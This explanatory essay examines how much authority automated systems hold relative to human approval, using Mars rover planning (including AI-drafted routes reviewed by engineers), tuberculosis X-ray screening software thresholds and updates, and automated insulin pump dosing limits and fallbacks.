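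Before AEGIS, a rover could use the hours after a drive only by aiming blind, in a direction chosen in advance. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of unexplored ground, AEGIS on Curiosity hit the type of material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, against about 24% expected without it. The 24% is an estimate of what blind pointing would have hit, so this wasn't a side-by-side trial. JPL reports a similar gap over a period of about four years, with more than 86% for AEGIS and less than 20% for blind pointing.

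By May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. Scientists can delegate this choice because a poor target wastes only some laser shots and a little time. They still choose which rocks Perseverance drills for samples, because it carries a limited number of tubes.

AEGIS also gives people better information for those decisions. In one case JPL describes, measurements of targets the software had picked showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team drove on without using a sampling cycle there. Without AEGIS, getting those results would have taken another day.

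### What stopping costs

When something goes wrong, the rover usually stops the activity and waits for Earth. Stops are so common that engineers count many of them as normal. They expect every AutoNav drive to end when its time runs out, and most "no path" stops mean that the rover avoided an obstacle nobody had known about.

A stop may still delay the rover by a day or more, because the team has to diagnose it and send a new plan. Until 2023, the team also fixed the timing of activities in advance, so a small delay could ruin a day's work. Between sols 142 and 777, this happened eight times because a part hadn't warmed up by the scheduled time.

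The mission switched to software called On Board Planner on 5 October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how the planner adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take. People still supply the activities and their constraints. On sol 1250, a motor heater needed nearly 30 minutes longer than expected. The planner waited and then continued, which saved that activity, a later drive and two planning cycles. When an activity fails, the planner also cancels heating for anything that depended on it, which saves energy.

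Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) reports that the system raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. Waiting for people on Earth therefore reduces the science a rover can do, but only modestly. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team relied more on AutoNav and did less science along the way when it wanted to reach an ancient river delta quickly in 2022. The team gave the rover broader permission in advance because closer supervision would have slowed the drive.

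Stopping is usually safe for a rover, but one exception came from the stopping mechanism itself. When a rock jammed a steerable wheel, the brakes could close while the motor was still turning, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor five such events per mission. By early 2024, one motor had had three in 156 sols. JPL halted all driving for two weeks, traced the fault to pairs of brakes that shared a control channel, and changed the settings so that the motor slows under control before the brakes close. A mission that lasts years can tolerate a two-week halt, but few services on Earth could.

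Other rovers have stopped and never recovered. Spirit drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Opportunity ran on solar power and stopped communicating during a dust storm in 2018, when waiting used up energy it couldn't replace. Perseverance has a nuclear power source, so it can wait much longer.

A rover in difficulty can stay where it is, but a helicopter must first find somewhere to land. Ingenuity, the helicopter that Perseverance brought to Mars, also flew on commands sent in advance. It made 72 flights, but its rotor blades were damaged as it landed from the last one in January 2024. Advance approval still worked for most of those flights, and Ingenuity was an experiment that NASA could accept losing.

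### Routes drafted by a generative model

For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL used Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, to do planning work that rover planners normally do by hand. The model ran on Earth. According to NASA, it analysed orbital photographs and ground-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude assembled the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

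Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

NASA's announcement says the route was planned "without the input of human route planners", which slightly overstates it. According to Anthropic, engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level photographs that the model hadn't seen showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route more precisely there. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* also shows that human drivers set the first stretch on 10 December, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead, and that the rover's self-driving software could pick routes only inside keep-in zones.

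These corrections are probably the most useful part of the test for anyone designing an approval step. The reviewers found improvements because they had information the model lacked. A simulation using the same orbital map as the model presumably wouldn't reveal a ripple that the map shows poorly.

Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve the time needed to plan a route. The forecast comes from a company with an interest in the result, and two drives are too few to establish how often the model would make a dangerous mistake. Saving time could still matter because trained planners are scarce. Verma and colleagues report that new members of the robotic operations team need 2 to 12 months of half-time training, with rover planners at the long end. In February 2024, the team lost about 17% of its staff in one week, mostly to layoffs, and suspended work on several improvements.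 Drafting plans faster helps only if the team still has enough people to check them properly.

The method doesn't seem to have become routine. Perseverance broke Opportunity's distance record in October 2026, and Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, still described generative models for route planning as something the team was exploring. In the December test, approval came after the plan was finished and before it was sent to Mars, as it always had.

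### Crews that cannot wait for Earth

A spacecraft with people on board can't stop work and wait for a new plan as freely as a rover can. If a cabin is losing air or an astronaut is badly hurt, the delay could be fatal. But authority can move to the crew, with mission control on Earth becoming an adviser whose answers arrive late. This is very different from the International Space Station, where controllers on the ground manage many of the systems and can talk astronauts through a repair.

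NASA tested this change in 2012 in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock spacecraft at its centre in Houston. Jeremy Frank, Lilijana Spirkovska and colleagues reported the results in *Autonomous Mission Operations* (2013). Crews and flight controllers worked through ordinary tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The one-way delay matched that for the Moon (a few seconds at most), a nearby asteroid (50 seconds) or Mars when it is fairly close (300 seconds). One version of each scenario followed the space station practice of the time, and the other gave both sides extra aids such as text messages, better displays of procedures and software that helped to interpret alarms.

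Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the controllers. Between delays of 50 and 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose further with current practice but stayed level or fell with the extra tools. One plausible reason is that at 50 seconds a crew is still tempted to ask and wait, while at 300 seconds it has to get on with the work, which it can do only if the information is on board. The test relied mainly on participants' own ratings, and nobody's life depended on the outcome, so it is better evidence of how hard the work felt than of whether crews would make the right decision in a real emergency.

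In a later study, Kintz, Chou and colleagues (2016) followed three astronauts on the space station and 18 people supporting them from the ground, who did some tasks with a 50-second communication delay each way. With the delay, they rated their communication as worse and reported more stress and frustration. Both studies suggest that having someone on site isn't enough when that person is used to relying on experts elsewhere. Before the delay begins, the crew needs the procedures, the diagnostic tools and the authority to act.

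## Chest X-ray software in clinics without a radiologist

A health worker in a remote clinic, like a crew far from Earth, is on site but used to relying on an expert elsewhere. In tuberculosis screening, that expert is the radiologist who reads the chest X-rays. Tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs, killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. About 10.7 million people fell ill that year, and roughly 2.4 million of them went undiagnosed or unreported, according to *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026).

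Asking people about coughs and fevers misses many cases of tuberculosis. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from Africa and Asia in which 40–79% of people with infectious tuberculosis didn't report the classic symptoms. X-rays find many of these people, and portable machines work in a tent or a market. But the countries with the most tuberculosis tend to have few radiologists, so screening programmes use computer-aided detection, software that scores each image for signs of the disease. Some products can run on a computer beside the X-ray machine, without an internet connection.

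Tuberculosis usually develops over weeks or months, so waiting a few days for a radiologist rarely does much medical harm in itself. The clinic needs an answer sooner because the patient goes home. If a distant radiologist answers three days later, somebody has to find the patient again, and if the image never gets through, no radiologist reads it. A software score within minutes lets staff take a sample during the same visit.

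### From the X-ray to treatment

Tuberculosis screening software may give a chest X-ray 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't mean the person has a 30% chance of having the disease. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened in Uganda. Only 23.7% of those who scored 0.9 or higher tested positive, and the figure was 0.8% for those who scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

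The next step depends on a threshold the programme chose before the man arrived. If the threshold is 0.5, he goes home. If it is 0.1, a health worker asks him to cough up sputum, and a laboratory tests the sample for the bacterium's DNA. If the result is positive, a clinician arranges treatment.

Phillips and colleagues describe this process in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières screened residents from a mobile truck. Anyone with symptoms or a score above the threshold had to give a sputum sample. A radiologist read every X-ray until the software arrived, and then read only those that scored above the threshold. Local laboratories tested the samples, and health centres treated the patients. A physician could also diagnose tuberculosis from symptoms and X-rays without a positive laboratory test.

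The programme sets the score threshold in advance, the health worker acts on the score, and the laboratory and a clinician confirm the disease before treatment. If the software wrongly flags a healthy person, the laboratory test will usually correct the error. But if it gives a low score to a sick person who has no symptoms, that person goes home without anyone looking at the image.

*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, a study of district health facilities in Vietnam, compares two ways of using software alongside physicians. At these facilities, the software and the physicians read every image in parallel, which was easier to arrange. The study concludes that district physicians, who have less expertise than those in larger hospitals, would probably have benefited more from a "CAD-first" system, in which they reread only the images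 that the software flags. The drawback of that system is that it relies more heavily on the threshold for flagging an image.

### WHO's position and the Dhaka benchmark

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommended that programmes may use this software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both screening, which includes people who haven't sought care, and triage, which sorts patients who come in with symptoms or other signs of risk. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

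According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its expert group considered three software products, each set to flag 90% of people with tuberculosis (90% sensitivity). The group found that their accuracy, which also depends on the share of people without the disease whom they clear (specificity), largely overlapped with that of human readers. It noted that the readers in those studies were probably more skilled than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics. The group also had no evidence that the software could detect other lung diseases. That matters more where there is no radiologist, because a patient with a lung tumour could get a low tuberculosis score and go home.

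WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline, and in June 2025 it approved six products after an independent evaluation. According to the announcement, republished by the European patient group EATG (*WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025), WHO still doesn't recommend the software for under-15s, and people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment.

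In the best-known comparison with radiologists, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues tested five products on X-rays from three screening centres in Dhaka (*Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, 2020). *The Lancet Digital Health* published the results, based on 23,954 images, in 2021. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries* that all five products outperformed the local radiologists and could halve the number of follow-up laboratory tests. Only qXR and CAD4TB met WHO's target of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

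*Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that radiologists reading 12,890 images from the Dhaka centres had a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 62.8%. At the same sensitivity, CAD4TB version 7 had a specificity of 76.0% and qXR version 3 had 76.6%. The centres asked everyone for sputum whatever their X-ray showed, so the study could count the cases that the software missed. But everyone in the study had symptoms, so it is better evidence for triage than for screening people in a market.

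### A threshold for 1,000 people

Sung and colleagues studied that second situation. Between June 2022 and March 2024, their teams set up tents near health facilities, markets and transit hubs around Kampala. They offered a portable X-ray to people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, and qXR version 3.2 scored the images on the spot. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, the estimated sensitivity was 79.1% and the specificity 94.8%. At a threshold of 0.1, the estimated sensitivity rose to 89.9% and the specificity fell to 83.6%.

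If 10 people in 1,000 have tuberculosis, which is slightly more than in the Ugandan study, these figures give the following results:

| Per 1,000 people screened | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| People with tuberculosis missed | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| People without tuberculosis flagged | 51 | 162 |
| Laboratory tests needed | 59 | 171 |

The lower threshold finds about one more case and needs 112 more tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many tests the laboratory can run. If it can run only 80 for every 1,000 people screened, then at a threshold of 0.5 it can test everyone the software flags and find about eight cases. At 0.1, it can test fewer than half of those flagged. If it tests samples in order of arrival, it will find only about four cases, so the lower threshold misses more people although it seems more cautious.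 Testing the people with the highest scores first would avoid this.

In Uganda, the programme started with a threshold of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly to use spare testing capacity for research. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, treat the threshold as a decision for the programme, based on how common the disease is locally, how many tests the laboratory can run and how many missed cases the programme will accept. Programmes have often chosen it less carefully, and *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* describes their strategies as "diverse and unstructured".

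The same software version should give the same scores offline, so the Ugandan figures probably apply to an offline clinic that serves similar people. The laboratory may still be some distance away. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* recommends molecular tests that staff can run close to the patient, tongue swabs for people who can't produce sputum, and pooling, in which a laboratory tests several samples together and retests them individually only if the pool is positive. In the example, pooling samples in fours would cut the 171 tests to about 76, which the laboratory could manage, provided that mixing didn't hide weak positives.

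The sensitivity figures depend on an assumption. The Ugandan teams didn't ask people who scored below 0.1 for sputum, so Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity would fall from 79.1% to 65.6% at the higher threshold and from 89.9% to 74.5% at the lower one. Counting the cases found doesn't show how many were missed. *Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB* reports that a programme aiming to reach remote communities in Nigeria screened 94,694 people with ten portable machines in 2022. Its yield was useful, with one case found for every 39 people screened in the north and every 37 in the south. The programme also screened children from the age of four, well below WHO's age limit.

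A programme can set more precise thresholds by using different ones for different groups. In Uganda, a score of about 0.25 corresponded to a 1% chance of a positive test for men aged 40 and over, compared with 0.44 for women of the same age. If the programme tests everyone with at least a 1% chance, a 45-year-old man with a score of 0.3 gets a test and a woman of his age with the same score doesn't. But with thresholds based on a 2% chance, sensitivity rose only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

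### When an update changes the scores

Developers release new versions of the software often, and the same number can mean something different in each one. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of CAD4TB, which scores images from 0 to 100, on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them. With the threshold fixed at 40, the results were:

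| CAD4TB version | People sent for a sputum test | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33.3% |

All three versions distinguished sick people from healthy ones about equally well, but their scores were distributed differently. To match a radiologist's sensitivity, the programme would have needed a threshold of 40 in version 5, 47 in version 6 and 20 in version 7.

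If a clinic moved from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold, the number of missed cases would triple. The clinic might still think the update had gone well, because its laboratory would have less than a quarter as many samples to test and the share of positive results would rise from about 2% to more than 6%.

Other updates have the opposite effect. Codlin and colleagues compared two versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City with valid laboratory results. At an unchanged threshold of 0.217, the newer version raised sensitivity from 90.4% to 96.4% but cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. The laboratory would have had to run 36.4% more tests to find 6.7% more cases. Raising the threshold to 0.480 returned both measures close to their old values. In the Dhaka comparison by Qin and colleagues, qXR needed almost no adjustment, since the threshold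 for 90% sensitivity was 61 in version 2 and 60 in version 3.

A programme can't predict which of these will happen, because developers treat the changes as trade secrets. It also can't rely on an improvement measured elsewhere, since CAD4TB version 7 was clearly better than version 6 in Dhaka but no better in rural South Africa. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make developers disclose their changes, and Nguyen and colleagues call for strict version control and a new check after every substantial update.

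Poor connectivity makes it harder to check whether the threshold still works. The scores may be on a clinic's laptop and the test results in a laboratory's records, and somebody has to combine them before anyone can do the check. Clinics may also run different versions at the same time, so each log entry needs the version and threshold as well as the score. But an offline computer keeps its old version until somebody installs a new one, so the programme can test the update first.

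Even a complete log usually lacks test results for people with low scores and no symptoms. Testing a random sample of them would help, but if one in 1,000 has tuberculosis, the programme would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Rerunning old X-rays is much cheaper. Codlin and colleagues could compare the Lunit versions because the screening teams had copied the images onto a hard drive after each event. A programme that does the same can run both versions offline on images with known results and choose a new threshold that matches the old sensitivity. It still needs the first local calibration, because the images with known results come from people selected for testing and include too few normal X-rays.

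### Whether staff override the score

A health worker who can't read X-rays may follow the score without judgement, a habit known as automation bias. The patient may then get an unnecessary laboratory test if the score is high, or could be sent home coughing without a test if it is low. Manila's rule that symptoms alone are enough for a test protects only patients who have symptoms. In Codlin and colleagues' sample, 47.5% of people with a positive test had none.

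Staff who do have some training may have the opposite problem. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, studied 3,705 outpatients at 13 township health centres in Henan, China. Local radiologists read each X-ray, then saw the result from software called JF CXR-1 and could change their reading. Of the 226 images that the software flagged as active tuberculosis but the radiologists had read as negative, the radiologists accepted the software's result for only 30.

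Most of the radiologists' refusals were right, since Cao and colleagues' figures imply that an expert panel saw active tuberculosis in only 45 to 51 of the 226 images. But even if all 30 changes of mind were correct, the radiologists still rejected at least 15 images that the panel considered positive. Their first readings had a sensitivity of 32.9% and a specificity of 99.3%, compared with 92.1% and 94.5% for the software. The panel judged X-rays rather than laboratory cultures, so these figures measure agreement with specialists and may not match the true number of infections.

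Other programmes have also been reluctant to let the software replace a human reader. *Early user experience and lessons learned using ultra-portable digital X-ray*, based on interviews with healthcare providers, found only one site that trusted it to do so. Most still required a radiologist or another clinician to interpret the image. That protects against accepting the software's result unchecked, but clinics with nobody qualified to read X-rays can't meet this requirement, and the Henan results suggest that a poorly trained reader may add little.

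Staff can still contribute information that isn't in the image. Old tuberculosis scars can look like active disease. In Henan, the software wrongly flagged 20 of the 36 people who had had tuberculosis before but no longer had it. A health worker who asks about a patient's history can warn the clinician that a high score may reflect an old infection, though the patient still needs a test because the disease can return.

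A sensible rule would therefore let staff add a test but not cancel one. In Henan, testing everyone the radiologists or the software flagged would have taken 277 tests, compared with 51 using the radiologists' first readings alone. It would have found at least 70 of the 76 patients the experts considered to have active tuberculosis, instead of 25.

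## Insulin pumps that dose between the patient's decisions

An automated insulin pump makes hundreds of decisions a day about a patient, compared with one per visit at a tuberculosis clinic. The patient who wears the pump is also its local operator. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood, so they must take it for life. With too little insulin, glucose climbs over hours and acids can build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to a seizure, unconsciousness or death.

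### The five-minute loop

A pump delivers a slow background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, that cover meals or bring down high glucose. Most current automated products are "hybrid closed-loop" systems, in which software controls the basal supply but the patient still announces meals.

A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to the pump about every five minutes. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, a pump that sticks to the skin, the software predicts glucose an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses insulin accordingly (*Omnipod 5 Caregiver Guide*). It always pauses insulin when glucose is below 60 mg/dL. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). According to the US medical device regulator, the software runs on the pump itself (FDA, 2025), so dosing doesn't depend on a data centre.

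Many of these programs use conventional control methods rather than large trained models. The MiniMed 670G, an early system, reacts to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Other systems use model predictive control, which estimates how possible doses would affect future glucose and picks the best dose.

A system that adjusts insulin every five minutes does so 288 times a day. If the patient had to approve each adjustment and took ten seconds each time, approvals would take 48 minutes a day, and 96 of the requests would arrive during eight hours of sleep. The obstacle is the number of requests rather than latency, since a person wearing the pump could usually answer in time. The patient could also rarely add anything useful to the sensor's readings of a small overnight drift.

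The doses also differ greatly in size. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026), a guide for clinicians, calculates settings from a person's total daily insulin. For someone who uses 40 units, half goes to the basal supply, or 0.83 units an hour and 0.07 units every five minutes. One unit covers about 11 grams of carbohydrate, so a meal with 60 grams needs 5.3 units, as much as 77 of the five-minute portions. An error in one small portion hardly matters, and the software can correct it five minutes later, but nobody can remove a meal dose once it has been injected.

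### Food, exercise and illness

The sensor can't detect a meal until glucose starts to rise. Insulin given then is late, because even the fast-acting kinds take an hour or so to reach their full effect. The patient knows about the meal in advance, so they enter the carbohydrates, check the dose the pump suggests and confirm it. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem t:slim X2 Control IQ supplement* tells patients that this pump keeps glucose in range when things are stable but responds less well to rapid changes from food or exercise.

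Patients make mistakes too, and their private knowledge is useful only if they remember to pass it on. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review from July 2026, notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or forget to enter them.

Exercise usually lowers the need for insulin, sometimes for hours afterwards. Omnipod 5 users can turn on an Activity feature, which reduces automatic delivery and sets the target glucose to 150 mg/dL. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) explains that users choose a duration of 1 to 24 hours, after which normal dosing resumes automatically. The user therefore approves the change in advance for a limited time, and that approval stays in force if the sensor signal drops during a run.

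Illness can raise insulin needs, and someone who vomits after a meal may have insulin in their body for food they didn't keep down. Patients can also notice that the sensor is wrong. If they feel shaky while it shows a normal value, Insulet tells them to test a drop of blood with a separate meter, and to switch to manual mode if the sensor seems inaccurate. A falsely high reading can make the pump deliver a dangerous amount of insulin.

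### Dose limits as advance approval

Control-IQ+, which runs on pumps from Tandem Diabetes Care, has wider authority than software that only adjusts basal insulin. Tandem's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* says the software can also give correction boluses without the patient's approval. According to Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system*, if the software predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, it calculates the dose needed to reach 110 and delivers 60% of it. A Tandem quick guide hosted by Manuals.plus says the software can give at most one such dose an hour.

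By NHS Forth Valley's formula, one unit lowers glucose by about 42.5 mg/dL for the person who uses 40 units a day. If the software predicts 220 mg/dL and no earlier insulin is still active, the full correction is 110 ÷ 42.5, or 2.6 units, and the pump gives 1.6. Withholding the other 40% leaves a margin in case the prediction is wrong or the patient is about to exercise. The patient can still add insulin, and the pump can give another correction after an hour if glucose remains too high.

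These calculations depend on personal settings. Tandem Diabetes Care tells users that only their healthcare provider can determine their basal rates, carbohydrate ratios, correction factors and glucose target. The clinician therefore approves the settings, and the software applies them thousands of times before the next appointment.

Omnipod 5 also has a maximum for automatic delivery, which the software calculates from the person's recent insulin use and can change with each new Pod. Users can't set this maximum directly. They can set a maximum basal rate for manual mode, but lowering it doesn't restrict automatic delivery. Baum and Laux wouldn't count the automatic maximum as oversight, but it may still be a good safety feature, since a frustrated patient can't raise it on the spot.

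### When the sensor signal drops

Pump and sensor communicate by short-range radio, which interference or the wearer's own body can block. The problem is common enough to annoy people. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which followed users of an open-source system, connectivity and communication made up 27% of the issues they reported. Insulet's guide describes what Omnipod 5 does when readings stop in automated mode:

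| Time without readings | Insulin delivery | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | The pump remains in full automated mode | No missing-readings alarm yet |
| 20 minutes | Every five minutes, the pump picks the lower of two basal rates; if it had already paused insulin, the pause can continue | The app shows "Limited" |
| 1 hour | Any earlier pause ends and the pump delivers the lower rate | The Pod beeps every hour; the phone or controller sounds and vibrates every 15 minutes until the user responds |
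| Readings return | Full automatic dosing resumes | None |

One of the two rates is the basal programme the patient would use in manual mode at that time of day, and the other is the rate the software has learned from recent use. If the programme is set to 0.8 units an hour, the pump delivers 0.8 when the learned rate is 1.0, and 0.6 when the learned rate is 0.6. The design favours giving too little insulin, which makes sense because a moderate shortage usually does harm more slowly than an overdose, leaving more time to respond.

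But the preset rate doesn't respond to glucose. Suppose someone takes 5.3 units of insulin for dinner, eats only half the meal and falls asleep just as the sensor signal fails. With a working sensor, the software would reduce or pause the basal supply as glucose fell. Without one, the pump keeps delivering the lower rate. The alarm is supposed to prompt the patient to step in, but it sounds only after an hour and may not wake them.

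After the alarm, the user should acknowledge it and check whether the sensor has failed, expired or lost contact with the Pod. A Dexcom user may still see readings on their phone, because the sensor can connect to the phone separately. The user can wait for the connection to return or switch to the manual programme. They can also test their blood with a meter and decide for themselves whether they need food or insulin. The pump takes its fallback action without waiting for an answer, unlike Friday, the meeting agent in the Electric Elves experiment.

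An earlier alarm would give the patient more time, but it would also sound for many gaps that end by themselves, and the extra time doesn't help if people ignore the alarm. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a December 2025 review, cites a survey in which about 25% of parents and carers admitted not responding when a child's glucose alarms went off repeatedly.

Wrong readings are harder to detect than missing ones. Omnipod 5 checks for them indirectly, by raising a "check blood glucose" alarm if it has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for a long time and glucose hasn't responded as predicted. The sensor may be wrong, the insulin may be leaking, or the patient may need more food or insulin. On older Pods, users had to switch to manual mode for at least five minutes after the alarm. Newer Pods use the limited mode until the user confirms the check, which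 is less work for the user and keeps a fallback running.

### The MiniMed 670G and the cost of asking

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in September 2016, was the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes an early three-month study without a control group. Time in range, the share of time that glucose stays within target, rose from 60% to 67% among 30 adolescents and from 69% to 74% among 94 adults, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

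In ordinary clinics, many people stopped using the pump's automatic mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 users aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using the mode within three months, and 33% had stopped by one year. Of those 26 people, 16 blamed sensor problems. Three cited trouble getting supplies, three cited fear of hypoglycaemia, two preferred injections and two cited sport.

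Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports similar findings by Cari Berget and colleagues in Colorado. Their 92 patients, whose average age was 16, used automatic mode 65.5% of the time in the first month but only 51.2% by month six. By then, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using it.

According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, users had to calibrate the system's sensor two to four times a day, and the sensor's labelling required a fingerstick test before anyone used a reading to choose a dose. The pump also switched out of automatic mode in some situations. Gregory Goodwin of Boston Children's Hospital told Medicine Matters that this could happen when glucose stayed high for too long, and that the user then had to take over.

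In a trial with children aged 7 to 13, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* counted 5.8 exits from automatic mode per child per week, or one every 29 hours. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* found 8.4 exits a week and 4.3 calibrations a day in the first two weeks of automatic mode. Those exits and calibrations add up to about 38 interruptions a week, not counting meals or other alarms. By the third month there were still about 28 a week.

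According to Bailey, a diabetes specialist quoted by The Hospitalist, regulators originally regarded the forced exits as a safety feature because they considered standard treatment safe. That assumption was doubtful, because a patient whose glucose has been high for hours is already having trouble, and the exit gave them more work while removing the automatic adjustments. Handing control to a person is a safe fallback only if that person is likely to do better than the machine at that moment.

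In Berget's group, 21 of the 28 people who gave up automatic mode also stopped wearing the glucose sensor. Requests meant to keep patients involved may therefore have left some of them with less information about their glucose than before.

These studies don't isolate the effect of the requests. A poor sensor causes both bad readings and extra alarms, and people also quit over adhesive, supplies and cost. Results also varied between groups. In *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, only 6 of 71 children on hybrid closed-loop treatment stopped using automatic mode within six months. The limbic reported a study of 276 users of the 670G in which people aged 60 and over used it 85% of the time and kept this up for a year, while use among under-18s averaged 71% and declined.

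Trials may also underestimate the burden. Medicine Matters reports a dropout rate of 38% in Goodwin's study, compared with 5% in the trial that led to approval for the same age group. Trial participants are often unusually motivated and get more help, so a manufacturer that uses their behavior to predict whether people will answer every request is likely to be too optimistic.

### Systems that ask less

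Medtronic's later 780G algorithm gives automatic correction boluses. In FLAIR, a direct comparison with the 670G, adolescents and young adults using the newer algorithm spent more time in the target glucose range, had similar amounts of hypoglycaemia and received fewer alerts. The two algorithms differed in several ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to fewer alerts alone. But the result does show that more requests for help don't necessarily make a pump safer.

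The main test of Control-IQ was the International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published by Brown and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to six months with the system or with a pump and glucose sensor that didn't automate dosing in the same way. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Participants kept the automation on a median of 90% of the time, and nobody dropped out.

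In 2022, the same journal published a 13-week trial of the "bionic pancreas", which needs less information from its users. They enter their body weight at the start and describe each meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. The trial randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 to the bionic pancreas or usual care. Average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the bionic pancreas and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe hypoglycaemia was more frequent with the bionic pancreas (17.7 events per 100 person-years against 10.8), though chance could explain the difference. A rough description of each meal therefore seems to be enough for many people, but the trial was too short to show how often rare emergencies occur.

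Other systems need no meal announcement. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a January 2026 review, describes a study in which 16 adolescents at a camp used open-source software in three ways for three days each: entering carbohydrates, giving a rough description of the meal, or announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 1.05% of the time when they entered carbohydrates and 0.0% in the other two modes. One plausible reason is that a person who overestimates a meal gets too much insulin at once. The study was too small to detect modest differences, and risks are easier to take at a supervised camp than at home.

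Absolute results were weaker in patients who are harder to treat. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports a crossover trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automatic system and conventional treatment for 20 days each. Time in range was 52.8% with the automatic system and 37.7% without it. One episode of severe hypoglycaemia occurred during the automatic period, while the algorithm wasn't running. People with type 2 diabetes often still produce some insulin, so these figures don't transfer directly to type 1.

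Patients can keep authority over dosing even when they no longer announce meals. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025) describes a trial in which 24 teenagers used the same kind of system for eight weeks. The system had optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions to make dosing stronger or weaker, and the researchers told participants not to use them routinely. Patients could still act on information the sensor lacked, but they didn't have to announce every meal.

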